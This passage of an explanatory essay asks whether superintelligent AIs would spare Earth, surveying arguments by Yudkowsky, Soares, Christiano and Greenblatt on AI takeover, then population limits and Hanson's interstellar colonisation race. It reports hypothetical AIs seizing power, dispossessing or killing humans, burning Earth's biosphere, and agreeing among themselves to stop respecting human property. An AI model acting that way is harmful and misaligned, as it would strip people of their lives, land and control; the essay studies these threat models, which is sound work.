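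Offers for land would begin to fall before orbital power was available. If everyone expected orbital power to cost $15 in ten years, a buyer would pay only for ten years of high rent plus the farm's value afterwards, or about $137,000 a hectare, less than half the earlier price. A company that expected land to lose most of its value would also prefer to rent it, so more families would still own their land when the panels wore out. Easements would cost less too, because the right to build would be worth less.

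If expansion into space came late, most of the selling could happen while Earth was full and reaching orbit was still expensive. Prices would fall after companies had bought the land, and a family that had saved its money could buy a similar farm for about a twentieth of what it had received. The lower prices would not help families that had spent the money or tenants who had never received any, and companies might keep the land that held their reactors and factories.

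Owners of city buildings and copper ore would keep getting offers even then, because space has no cheap substitute for either.

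## Does the low cost of sparing Earth protect it?

The farm families of Kentucky and Wisconsin could refuse to sell their land because a court would have stopped anyone from simply taking it. AIs too powerful for any court to stop would leave Earth alone only if they chose to. Some people expect them to, because Earth is such a small part of the resources in space that they would give up almost nothing by sparing it.

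### Yudkowsky's billionaire

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would take little of its energy. A superintelligence that built a Dyson swarm could leave a gap in it so that sunlight still reached Earth. Earth receives about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light, so the gap would reduce the AI's energy supply by about that fraction. Yudkowsky applied the same fraction to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, who had about $170 billion, and got $77. He argued that Arnault would not send you $77 just because he could easily afford it.

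Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. In Yudkowsky's view, whether he wants it matters far more than the size of his fortune. An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

He also rejected the reply that humans could pay for their sunlight. The principle of comparative advantage assumes that both trading parties continue to exist. It doesn't show that the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking the weaker one's land. When cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and owners sent them to glue factories.

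Readers of the essay's copy on LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Others replied that he chose the causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that nothing obliges an AI to choose humans. One reader instead imagined that Arnault takes over your company, which earned $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns billions. If you asked him for $77 a year so that you don't starve, he would probably agree. This is closer to the human situation because people would be asking to keep something they already had, but it assumes that Arnault has ordinary human sympathy, and people disagree about whether an AI would have any.

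### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023), also of MIRI, considers the suggestion that an AI with no feelings about humans would mine asteroids instead of using up Earth. He answers that it could do both, and that it would burn the living things on Earth for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them.

All life on Earth holds about $2 \times 10^{22}$ joules of chemical energy, or roughly 34 years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An AI with a Dyson swarm would therefore gain almost nothing from burning forests, but one still confined to Earth and short of power might gain a lot.

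Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about timing in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "refusing to use up the Earth costs time," because an AI starts out on Earth, where it could boil away the oceans to cool its computers and has plenty of matter to build with.

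They add that leaving a gap in a swarm takes some effort. The gap would also give up more light than Earth receives. The Sun appears half a degree wide from Earth, and full daylight requires that nothing block any part of it. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the clear patch would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across. It would let through one part in 75,000 of the Sun's light, nearly all of which would miss Earth. Collectors at that distance circle the Sun in 88 days, so each one would have to turn edge-on whenever it crossed the patch. Other collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed Earth, but someone would have to build them.

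Heat is the worse problem. A swarm would turn almost all the light it catches into heat and radiate it as infrared. If it radiated evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets from sunlight. If the gap stayed open, the total would roughly double, and the planet would warm by about 50°C before feedbacks. If the gap closed, Earth would be warm and dark. Soares expected it to freeze, which would happen only if the swarm sent its heat elsewhere, but crops would die without sunlight either way. Keeping Earth livable would therefore require designing the swarm for that purpose, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

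Soares gives another reason for an indifferent AI to get rid of people: a species that has built one superintelligence might build another. A commenter replied that even several AI guards for each human would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied under Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of the gain would come from expanding faster. Expanding as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

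Christiano argued that when sparing Earth takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference decides the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and honouring gods. In a later exchange, collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), he estimated that humans would give well over a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures, so an AI a million times less kind would still give a trillionth.

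He still put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another, or might kill people while the AIs were still weak enough to need to.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, reaches similar figures. He expects that keeping people alive would slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year, and would use well below a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AIs would have some small motive to keep humans alive and that this motive would be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing them. Counting other causes of death, he guesses that about half of all people would die after a takeover and that extinction is about 25% likely.

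Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that AIs seize nearly all power without paying for it, so humans are dispossessed even if they all survive. Keeping humans alive also takes fewer resources than keeping Earth. An AI with only a very small motive to spare humans might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. The separation view requires the AI to keep Earth, the option that uses the most resources.

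One commenter on Greenblatt's post disputed that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. A billionth of the reachable universe is several galaxies, each with something like a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys a peach every time, rather than an apple one time in a hundred. Likewise, an AI that liked having humans around, but liked what it could do with a galaxy more, would always take the galaxy.

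Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a share of whatever it has. People often do this, as when someone who gives 1% of their salary to charity gives more dollars after a raise. He thought that even people who try to do the most good overall would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. His critics replied that this describes humans, who are bad at grasping differences between large numbers, and that training might not give a superintelligence the same habit. Nobody can yet test whether it would, and the answer matters more to the argument than whether sparing Earth would take a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources.

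Soares doubted that people would welcome what a slightly kind AI did for them. It might grant every wish humans made until they had ruined themselves, or reshape them into something it preferred. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected an AI that thought hard about kindness to stop giving special weight to the creatures that happened to exist already. *Niceness is unnatural*, a related post, argues that human niceness has many specific features that a very different mind wouldn't share. Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and don't go ahead if the person regards the help as murder. He also pointed out that developers train AIs to imitate humans and reward them for behaving kindly, which seems at least as likely as human evolution to produce some kindness.

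During the exchange, Soares became somewhat more open to the idea that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would conclude. He stayed sceptical that it would do right by them.

### What a delay costs

Christiano and Greenblatt both treat delay as the main cost of sparing Earth. The universe is expanding faster and faster, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A traveller who left today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within about 16.6 billion light years, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). The philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the affectable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Waiting uses up that distance at one light year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius $R$, so a delay of $\tau$ years loses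 a fraction

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\tau}{R}$$

which is one part in 5.5 billion for each year. Slower ships reach a smaller region but lose the same fraction. The EA Forum Wiki's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar figure by a cruder argument. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so one shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so each year of delay would lose a little less than one of them.

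The AI would lose about six billion stars by delaying a month, while the Earth's sunlight in Yudkowsky's example is less than a billionth of one star's output.

The loss from sparing Earth would be different for an AI that discounts the future, valuing a result next year less than the same result now, as a company does when it weighs an investment. The table shows the share of total value that such an AI would lose by finishing late.

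| Yearly discount rate | One month late | One year late | Four years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 66 billion | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 1% | 0.08% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 9% | 32% |
| 100% | 6% | 50% | 94% |

The table includes a four-year column because a month may be too short an estimate of the delay. An AI economy that stopped at the waste-heat limit would have about 140 times less energy for building in space than one that used all the sunlight reaching Earth, a difference of seven doublings. If industry in space doubled every six or seven months, as in the plan to take Mercury apart, the larger economy could finish at most about four years sooner. A patient AI that accepted this delay would lose less than a billionth of the value it could get from space, so Christiano's conclusion still holds. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it would lose nearly a third.

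An AI that would give up a fraction $k$ of everything it values to keep Earth livable will accept a short delay only if

$$k > \left(\rho + \frac{3}{R}\right)\tau$$

where $\rho$ is its discount rate. With Christiano's estimate for humans, a millionth, and a delay of one month, $\rho$ has to be below about 0.0012% a year. Hardly any human institution is that patient. An AI with a discount rate of 10% would need to care enough to give up nearly 1% of everything, which is a good deal more than slight concern.

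Discounting also undermines the claim that space is too vast for Earth to matter. At a discount rate of 10% a year, something that arrives in a century is worth about 1/14,000 as much as the same thing today. Distant galaxies would therefore count for almost nothing compared with nearby copper and sunlight.

No one knows how patient advanced AIs would be. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main ways slight concern could fail. He also thinks very impatient AIs would be less likely to attempt a takeover, because its benefits take time to arrive, and more likely to accept a deal with humans. AIs that work for companies might be impatient because their owners are. Interest rates would be very high in an economy that doubled every year, so a firm that borrowed at those rates would belong in the bottom row of the table. Where AIs compete, the ones that expand fastest may end up with most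 of the resources.

### Who pays when AIs compete

The argument so far assumes a single AI, which gives up all the resources that sparing Earth requires and gets whatever satisfaction comes from it. If there are many AIs, those near Earth give up most of the resources, while everyone who cares about the planet benefits.

Suppose a hundred AI companies of equal size would each give up 0.1% of their wealth to keep Earth livable, and that holding back from building a reactor there would cost each of them 0.01%. If they all held back, each would gain ten times what it paid. But a company that held back alone would prevent only about a hundredth of the damage, which it values at 0.001% of its wealth, a tenth of the cost. So all hundred companies build their reactors, and Earth becomes unlivable even though each would have paid to prevent it.

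In practice the companies wouldn't bear equal costs. A limit on reactors on Earth would cost nothing to a company that mines Mercury, but it might cost a company with factories in Texas a tenth of its wealth. If the companies on Earth held a thousandth of all wealth, each of the others could cover their loss with about 0.01% of its own wealth. But each would prefer that the others paid, and a company with no interest in Texas could threaten to build there in order to be paid to stop.

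Rivalry can make a patient AI act impatiently. Christiano pointed out that a society gains almost nothing by expanding a couple of days sooner, but one member can gain a much larger share by expanding a couple of days before the others. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month to protect Earth ends up half the size of a rival that didn't. He thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

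Superintelligent AIs might be better than human governments at making agreements and checking that everyone keeps them. If so, they could easily share the losses from sparing Earth, but they could also agree more easily to stop respecting what humans own.

### Property rights instead of generosity

Although Arnault won't give you $77, he doesn't take $77 from you either, largely because courts protect your money and he needs the same courts to protect his. If AIs had to respect human property, humans would no longer depend on AIs' kindness, and whether the rules held would matter more than how much AIs gave up by sparing Earth.

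One participant in the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* thinks AIs might leave Earth some sunlight. Some countries have hardly any army, yet their neighbours don't invade them. The usual explanation is that war costs more than trade. AIs will enter a world that already has property law, and unlike horses they will be able to sign contracts with people, so they could grow rich within the system without overthrowing it.

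Another participant asked what would happen once AIs produced everything and humans lived on dividends and taxes. Each AI would be better off if they all agreed to stop paying, so human safety would depend on their failing to agree. Someone else asked who would enforce the contracts, and noted that governments have often eroded rights within a single lifetime, even in free countries.

AIs do have a reason to keep the rules, because each of them owns things too. If a group takes from its weakest members, the next weakest have reason to expect the same. This reason is stronger if AIs differ widely in power and can't be sure who will be weak later, and much weaker if they can draw a clear line between themselves and humans. Americans drew a line like that in the nineteenth century, when they respected one another's land titles but took the land of Native nations.

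The rules would also have to cover more than they do now. A deed to a farm gives its owner no claim on the sunlight that falls on it. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach build a tower that shaded the pool of the hotel next door, because the neighbour had no legal right to the light. No law forbids a company from putting collectors between Earth and the Sun. AI companies could respect every land title on Earth and still block the owners' sunlight or overheat the planet.

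A right to sunlight would be easiest to create before anyone had built a swarm, while the light was still worth nothing to AIs. Owners could sell the right, as farmers sell land, so people who wanted to keep Earth habitable would also need a rule against selling it.

Rules that protect people's sunlight would also have to last as long as a Dyson swarm, which could grow for decades and then stand for millions of years. If AIs had a 1% chance each year of abandoning human property rights, those rights would have a 37% chance of lasting a century. Raising that to 99% would require a yearly risk of about one in ten thousand.

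## Can expansion keep up with population growth in the long run?

AIs that left Earth to humans could still fill the rest of the solar system. The Sun's total output could support about thirty-one more doublings than the sunlight that reaches Earth. A population that kept growing after that would need other stars. It could not expand faster than light, and even that speed would be too slow for a population that keeps doubling.

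### Volume against doubling

Suppose that ships leave in every direction on the day the population uses all of the Sun's light. After $t$ years they can have reached, at best, every star within $t$ light years. If $c$ is the speed of light, the volume of that sphere and its yearly growth rate are

$$V = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (ct)^3, \qquad \frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The volume within reach therefore grows by 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% a year after a thousand years. Its doubling time at those points is 26 years and 260 years. A population that grows at a steady rate keeps the same doubling time, so it must eventually grow faster than this volume, however low that rate is.

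*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives a density of about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. About 17,000 stars therefore lie within 100 light years, which allows at most fourteen doublings in the first century. A population that doubled every year would need that many stars after fourteen years, when its ships could have reached only about fifty. It would run short even sooner, because the nearest star is 4.3 light years away and the population would need about twenty Suns by the time a ship arrived.

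| Years after the Sun's output runs out | Stars within reach at light speed | Suns needed at 1% growth a year | Suns needed at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 52 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 17,000 | 2.7 | $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | 17 million | 21,000 | $10^{301}$ |
| 10,000 | about 1 billion | $10^{43}$ | $10^{3010}$ |

The observable universe probably has no more than $10^{24}$ stars, and yearly doubling would require a million times that many within a century. At 1% growth a year, the stars within reach would be enough for about 1,800 years. The last row is smaller than the cube rule implies because our galaxy is a disc about 1,000 light years thick. Once ships have crossed its thickness, they can only spread sideways, and the growth rate of reachable stars falls to $2/t$.

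The table treats every star as equal to the Sun. Most are dimmer and a few are far brighter, but this hardly affects the result. If the average star were ten times as bright as the Sun, the first century would allow about three more doublings.

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*. He calculates that growth of 2.8% a year, the rate on the American frontier, would take 779 years to go from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's. He writes that colonising the galaxy would let exponential growth continue. But the galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, enough for about 37 doublings, and at 2.8% a year the population would need all of them within about 900 years. Jones estimates that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years to cross the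 galaxy. Spread over a million years, those 37 doublings would average growth of 0.0025% a year.

Expanding beyond the galaxy would add little room for population growth. The roughly 4 billion galaxies that ships could ever reach would let the population double about 68 times beyond what the Sun could support, and reaching them would take billions of years. Expansion can therefore delay Malthusian pressure, but ending it requires slower reproduction.

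### The light cage

The engineer Colin McInnes made a similar argument in 2002. As Wiley describes it, McInnes imagined a civilisation that expands as a sphere, just fast enough to keep its population density constant. If its population grows 1% a year, the sphere's edge has to move faster as the sphere gets bigger, and reaches the speed of light at a radius of 300 light years. McInnes called a sphere of this size the light cage. A civilisation that started with a sphere the size of Earth would fill the light cage in about 8,000 years, and after that crowding would inevitably increase.

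The cage's radius is $3c/r$, where $r$ is the growth rate, so faster growth or slower ships make it smaller. Wiley thinks 5% of the speed of light is more realistic, allowing for stops to build new ships. That reduces the radius to 15 light years, but the civilisation still takes 7,000 years to fill the cage because the early doublings take most of that time. If the population doubles every year, the radius is 4.3 light years even at the speed of light, which is about the distance to the nearest star.

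McInnes expected society to collapse at that point. Wiley doubts that a collapse would spread, because ships could carry only a few people between stars each year, so a crowded world could not overwhelm its neighbours with migrants. But the same limit would also keep emigration from relieving the crowded world.

Even the best possible expansion would do less and less for incomes. In the Malthusian equations, pay is steady when the population grows exactly as fast as its resources. If those resources grow at $3/t$, the steady wage is

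$$w = w^* + \frac{3}{t(\gamma+\delta)}$$

where $w^*$ is the logarithm of the wage without expansion, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly births and deaths respond to wages. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a 10% rise in human wages adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly population growth. After a thousand years of expansion at light speed, wages would be about 15% higher than without it, and after ten thousand years about 1.5% higher. If a 10% rise in pay were enough to make an AI population double within a year, the gain would be only about 0.4% after a single century. This also assumes that everyone shares in the new resources equally, which people far from the frontier could not count on.

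### Space as an outlet for surplus people

Humans are thousands of years away from the light cage, the point at which population growth would require expansion faster than light. People who proposed sending the surplus population to space were usually concerned with a much nearer problem.

The idea of relieving population pressure by settling other planets is older than Malthus's essay. *Planetary demographics and space colonization*, in The Space Review, traces it to 1758, when the Danish clergyman Otto Diederich Lütken mentioned settling other planets in an article on whether a larger population makes a country happier. He thought it did not, partly because nobody had invented a way to travel to other planets. Saether (1993) asks in the subtitle of *Otto Diederich Lütken* whether he was forty years ahead of Malthus. In the nineteenth century the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov also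 connected space travel with overcrowding, because he hoped that science would bring back the dead and expected them to need somewhere to live.

By the 1950s the idea of easing population growth by moving people into space was popular enough that the American biologist Garrett Hardin objected to it. In 1958 a Catholic official, Monsignor Irving DeBlanc, had recommended mass migration to space and deplored the view that birth control was the only answer to population growth. Hardin (1959) replied by calculating what such a migration would cost, in an article translated into Portuguese as *A Migração Interestelar e o Problema da População*.

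Hardin ruled out settling the other planets of the solar system and considered migration to the nearest star. On what he called fantastically optimistic assumptions, the journey would take 350 years. He guessed that a starship would need at least as much mass per person as a nuclear submarine, about 60,000 pounds, and would cost $50 a pound, or $3 million per passenger. The world's population was growing by 123,000 people a day, so removing one day's increase would cost $369 billion. Americans could have paid for this by giving up 82% of their income for a year.

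The world's population now grows by about 70 million people a year, or 190,000 a day. The yearly growth rate is half what it was in 1959, but the population is almost three times as large, so about one and a half times as many emigrants would have to leave each day as in 1959. Hardin's price of $3 million per person is roughly $33 million in today's money. At that price, sending one year's increase to the nearest star would cost about $2,300 trillion, some twenty times what the world produces in a year.

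Most of that cost comes from the choice of destination. O'Neill's colonies would orbit near Earth and be built with material from the Moon and asteroids. If each rocket carried 100 passengers at a tonne each, including seats, air and luggage, moving 190,000 people a day would take 1,900 flights. At the hoped-for launch price of $100 a kilogram, this would cost $7 trillion a year, or about 6% of world output, not counting housing. At the Falcon 9 price of $2,700 a kilogram, it would cost more than the world produces. Hardin's objection is therefore much weaker against colonies near Earth, but emigration would still be a very expensive substitute for contraception.

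O'Neill expected space colonies to multiply quickly enough to make a difference. In *The Futurist*, he described a new frontier a thousand times richer than the Americas had been 500 years earlier (O'Neill, 1976). He told the magazine Omni (1979) that his motives were largely humanistic. He wanted to avoid the much more regulated life that the Club of Rome, a group that had forecast limits to economic growth, thought a larger population would have to accept. In testimony reproduced by the National Space Society, he called the limits "absurdly high" once people could build with asteroids.

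Even ten thousand times Earth's land area would allow for only about thirteen doublings of the population. A population growing at 1.98% a year, as the world's once did, would fill that land in about 470 years, and one that doubled every year would fill it in about thirteen.

Moving people off Earth fast enough was a separate problem. O'Neill's 1974 article described Earth's population falling from 16.5 billion to 1.2 billion in thirty years. A 1975 letter in *Physics Today* objected that he had ignored how the colonists would leave Earth. If the population on Earth had kept growing by 1.98% a year, about 700 million people would have had to leave each year, nearly two million a day.

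Human population trends have since made the plan less necessary. According to The Space Review, the rich countries able to build space colonies have ageing populations, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere else. A poor, crowded world might want colonies but be unable to afford them, while people in a world rich enough to build them would feel less need to leave. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on detecting alien civilisations by their waste heat, argues that colony ships probably could not carry enough people to relieve population pressure, and that Europeans colonised the Americas mainly because they had learned to cross the ocean.

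Hardin's problem would be much worse for an AI population. If AIs on Earth had reached the waste-heat limit and their numbers were still doubling every year, companies would have to put 12 billion tonnes of hardware into orbit each year to house the increase. That would take about 330,000 rocket launches a day. Factories in space could build the computers instead, but then the off-world population would also be doubling, and within decades the speed of light would limit its growth.

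### How long is the postponement?

Someone who cares about the next few centuries might reasonably be satisfied with a long delay. A human population that grew by 1% a year after filling Earth would take more than two thousand years to use all of the Sun's light, and nearby stars could support it for many centuries after that. This would give people time to change their institutions and possibly to reconsider how many children to have.

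For AIs, the length of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast they multiply. A population that doubled every ten years would go through the thirty-one doublings the solar system allows in 310 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in less than three years, if industry in space could keep up.

Better technology would also extend the delay, because AIs could do more work with each watt. Making computers a million times more efficient would allow twenty more doublings, or twenty more years of growth at one doubling a year. AIs might also learn to take the Sun apart and use its matter as fuel. Even if they could turn all of its mass into energy, a population that started by using the Sun's present output and doubled every year would use it up in about 43 years. A one-off gain in technology, however large, adds a fixed number of doublings, so endless doubling would require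 technology to keep improving at the same pace forever.

### Choosing to grow more slowly

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that limits of this kind may explain why astronomers have found no aliens. Civilisations that grow exponentially may collapse or slow down before they fill the galaxy, while slower-growing ones may survive without having reached us. Wiley objects that fast growers have done better in human history, since expanding Western societies took over most of the planet.

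A civilisation could stop its population from outgrowing its resources and still expand through the galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* calculates that if each colony launched one slow ship every 10,000 years, the colonists would fill the galaxy within a billion years, even if no established colony was growing. It also argues, against Haqq-Misra and Baum, that reaching a limit might slow growth without causing a permanent collapse.

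AIs would have to limit their reproduction more than people do. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that immortals need stricter population control than mortals. If people live for eighty years, a population of a thousand can have about twelve births a year without growing. A thousand AIs that never delete a copy could make no new copies without growing. After a thousand years of expansion at light speed, every thousand AIs could make three copies a year without outgrowing their territory.

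Some AIs or their owners might refuse to limit their growth. If one AI in a million kept doubling every year while the rest held steady, its descendants would equal the rest in number after twenty years. Hardin saw the same problem with emigration. People willing to live under a starship's strict birth limits would leave, and those who rejected limits would stay and repopulate Earth. The argument assumes that children share their parents' attitudes, which is only partly true of people but would be almost exactly true of copies of an AI.

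Property rules could keep those who refuse to limit their numbers from harming everyone else. Under Bostrom's condition that whoever makes a copy must also provide for it, a lineage that multiplies without limit divides its wealth among more and more members and becomes poor, while owners who don't copy themselves keep what they have. Humans with land or shares could then stay rich in a crowded universe. The rule would not help workers without property.

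Engineers could also build a limit on copying into the AIs. Sagan and Newman feared that a mutated machine would escape such limits and consume the galaxy. Wiley answers that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime and often never develops cancer. His comparison deals with accidental errors, so it is less reassuring about an owner who removes the limit on purpose because extra copies are profitable.

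An agreement to limit copying would be easiest to enforce before anyone left for the stars. A signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so inspectors could watch the whole solar system and respond to cheating within days. If a colony 50 light years away broke the agreement, nobody on Earth would find out for 50 years, and a population that doubled every year could have doubled fifty times by then.

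## When does Hanson's race to the stars begin, and who wins it?

Colonists light years from home would be very hard to police. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how they would behave if nobody could police them, and concluded that the fastest movers would take over the frontier. He also concluded, with an important condition, that colonists would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. By then they would already have used the resources that are quickest to exploit, and some of the best of these are on Earth.

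### Oases and seeds

Hanson's model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, which are resource-rich places such as stars. Colonists cross the desert in seeds, vessels that carry enough equipment to start a new colony. Each colony grows and, after some years, launches its own seeds.

In Hanson's model, the first colonists to reach a star keep it. He assumed that nobody could enforce a claim to an uncolonised star, because the claimant would have to stop rivals travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony acts on its own wishes, and that the wave of colonisation has been spreading for a long time.

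Under these conditions, selection favours speed even if hardly anyone sets out to win. Colonists who linger at an oasis, or spend its resources on comfort, reach the next one late and find it occupied. After many generations, everyone at the leading edge of the wave descends from colonists who moved about as fast as anyone could. Hanson had made a similar argument about ems.

### One survivor per colony

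A lineage lasts only if enough of its seeds arrive. The expected number of arrivals per colony is

$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

Here $R$ is the resources the colony has built up by launch day, minus those used on its launching equipment. $C$ is the resources needed for each seed, so the colony can launch $R/C$ seeds. $A$ is the average number of seeds that must leave for one to survive the flight. It rises with distance because some seeds break down and others hit dust. If a colony can launch a million seeds and one in 250,000 survives the route, then $G$ is 4.

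Let $x$ be the length of a flight and $T$ the time from one landing to the next, including the years a colony spends growing. The lineage then advances at an average speed of $x/T$, and colonists at the leading edge choose their ships, routes and launch dates to solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \geq 1$$

If $G$ stayed below one, the lineage would die out. If it were above one, some colonists would trade their spare seeds for speed by launching sooner or aiming farther, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. This would go on until $G$ was exactly one, so on average only one of the seeds that leave a colony survives to found another.

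The outcome is Malthusian, even though the frontier has unlimited free land. A colony may multiply its resources a millionfold, but losses between the stars cancel the gain, so its lineage never becomes more numerous at the leading edge. Hanson's 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* compares life there to the subsistence lives of wild animals and most humans in history. He thought the colonists could still find value and happiness in it.

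They would also spend heavily on tougher seeds. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives a flight. If engineers halve the danger in each light year, one in a million survives, so the tougher seed is worth a million ordinary ones. Halving the danger again raises the odds to one in a thousand.

### Why colonists would wait

An invented example shows how the race determines the launch date. A new colony takes five years to brake and set itself up. It starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year for twenty years. Then the easy resources run out, and each further doubling takes ten years. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and dust destroys half of the remaining seeds in every light year.

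| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years from landing to landing | Speed of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 light years | 20 | 25% of light speed |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 light years | 35 | 29% |
| 20 | 1 million | 20 light years | 65 | 31% |
| 30 | 2 million | 21 light years | 77 | 27% |

Colonists move fastest if they leave after twenty years, just as their growth slows. Before then, another year at home doubles the number of seeds and adds a light year to the next flight. Afterwards, another year adds only a tenth of a light year.

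The rule does not depend on these numbers. Let $D$ be the number of times resources double in $s$ years of growth, $\delta$ the time a colony takes to set itself up, and $v$ the speed of the seeds. If half of the seeds die in every light year, $D$ is also the distance in light years that one of them survives, so the speed of the wave, $w$, is given by

$$\frac{1}{w} = \frac{s + \delta}{D} + \frac{1}{v}$$

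Colonists therefore want the highest value of $D/(s+\delta)$, the average number of doublings per year since they landed. That average rises as long as current growth is faster than the average, and current growth can drop below it only by slowing down. So no colony on the leading edge launches before its growth begins to slow.

This proof assumes that every light year is equally dangerous, however far a seed has already flown. Hanson found that this assumption causes a problem behind the leading edge, where colonists already occupy many stars. Each seed would always do better to fly on past the crowded stars, and if every colony planned that way, no seed would ever land.

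He reached the same conclusion about timing without that assumption, by considering a wave that has been moving for so long that its shape no longer changes. A colony in such a wave gains by waiting while its resources grow faster than the value of the next landing falls, and it launches when the two rates are equal. The value falls more and more slowly, so the rates can become equal only if growth slows.

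### What this would mean for Earth

Growth slows at an oasis when colonists have used the resources that are easiest to turn into more industry and must move on to worse ones. For an economy that starts on Earth, many of the easiest resources are on Earth, such as ore close to railways and flat land that a repair crew can drive to. If the first interstellar colonists followed Hanson's strategy, they would use these resources before leaving for other stars, which would be too late to spare Earth.

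If an economy doubled every year until it used all of the Sun's light, it would be ready to leave for the stars in about 44 years. Hanson thought collecting most of a star's light could take too long to give colonists an acceptable return, so growth might slow much earlier. In either case, Earth would probably reach the waste-heat limit first.

Hanson wrote that his timing result applies "to the extent that" the earliest colonists roughly follow the strategies of the leading edge. Selection takes many generations to remove the slower colonists, and the first people to leave the solar system would not have been through it. The result covers them only if they already want what selection would later favour, or want their distant descendants to win. A group that feared confiscation at home might leave as soon as it had a ship.

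The model also holds technology fixed, which is more plausible for the distant future than for the first departure. Hanson named technological change and attitudes to risk as the main gaps in his account of how colonisation begins.

Better technology would probably give colonists another reason to wait. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated when a later, faster ship overtakes an earlier one. Over a distance $L$, waiting $d$ years to travel at speed $v_2$ instead of $v_1$ pays off if

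$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d$$

On a flight of 20 light years at half the speed of light, a ship that leaves a year later arrives first if it is 2.6% faster. On a flight of a billion light years near the speed of light, it needs to be only about one part in a billion faster.

A race would also give AIs more to lose by leaving Earth habitable. A lone, patient AI would lose almost nothing if sparing Earth delayed its industry by a few years. In a race, a group that left four years after an equally fast rival would find that the rival already owned every star on their shared route. Any agreement to spare Earth would therefore have to bind all the racers, who would at least start out close enough to watch one another.

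### When the centre loses control

To stop colonists from racing, a government would have to control them extremely thoroughly. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson imagined one that kept all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years, with each colonist working to prevent differences in their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves. Colonisation would be slow if colonists with that personality preferred it to be.

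Hanson thought the outcome would be settled after interstellar ships become possible. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, its later ships are better and more numerous, so they can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. As growth and innovation slow, colonists who have left no longer fall behind in technology, and weapons from home are easier to dodge at long range. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer reach them in time.

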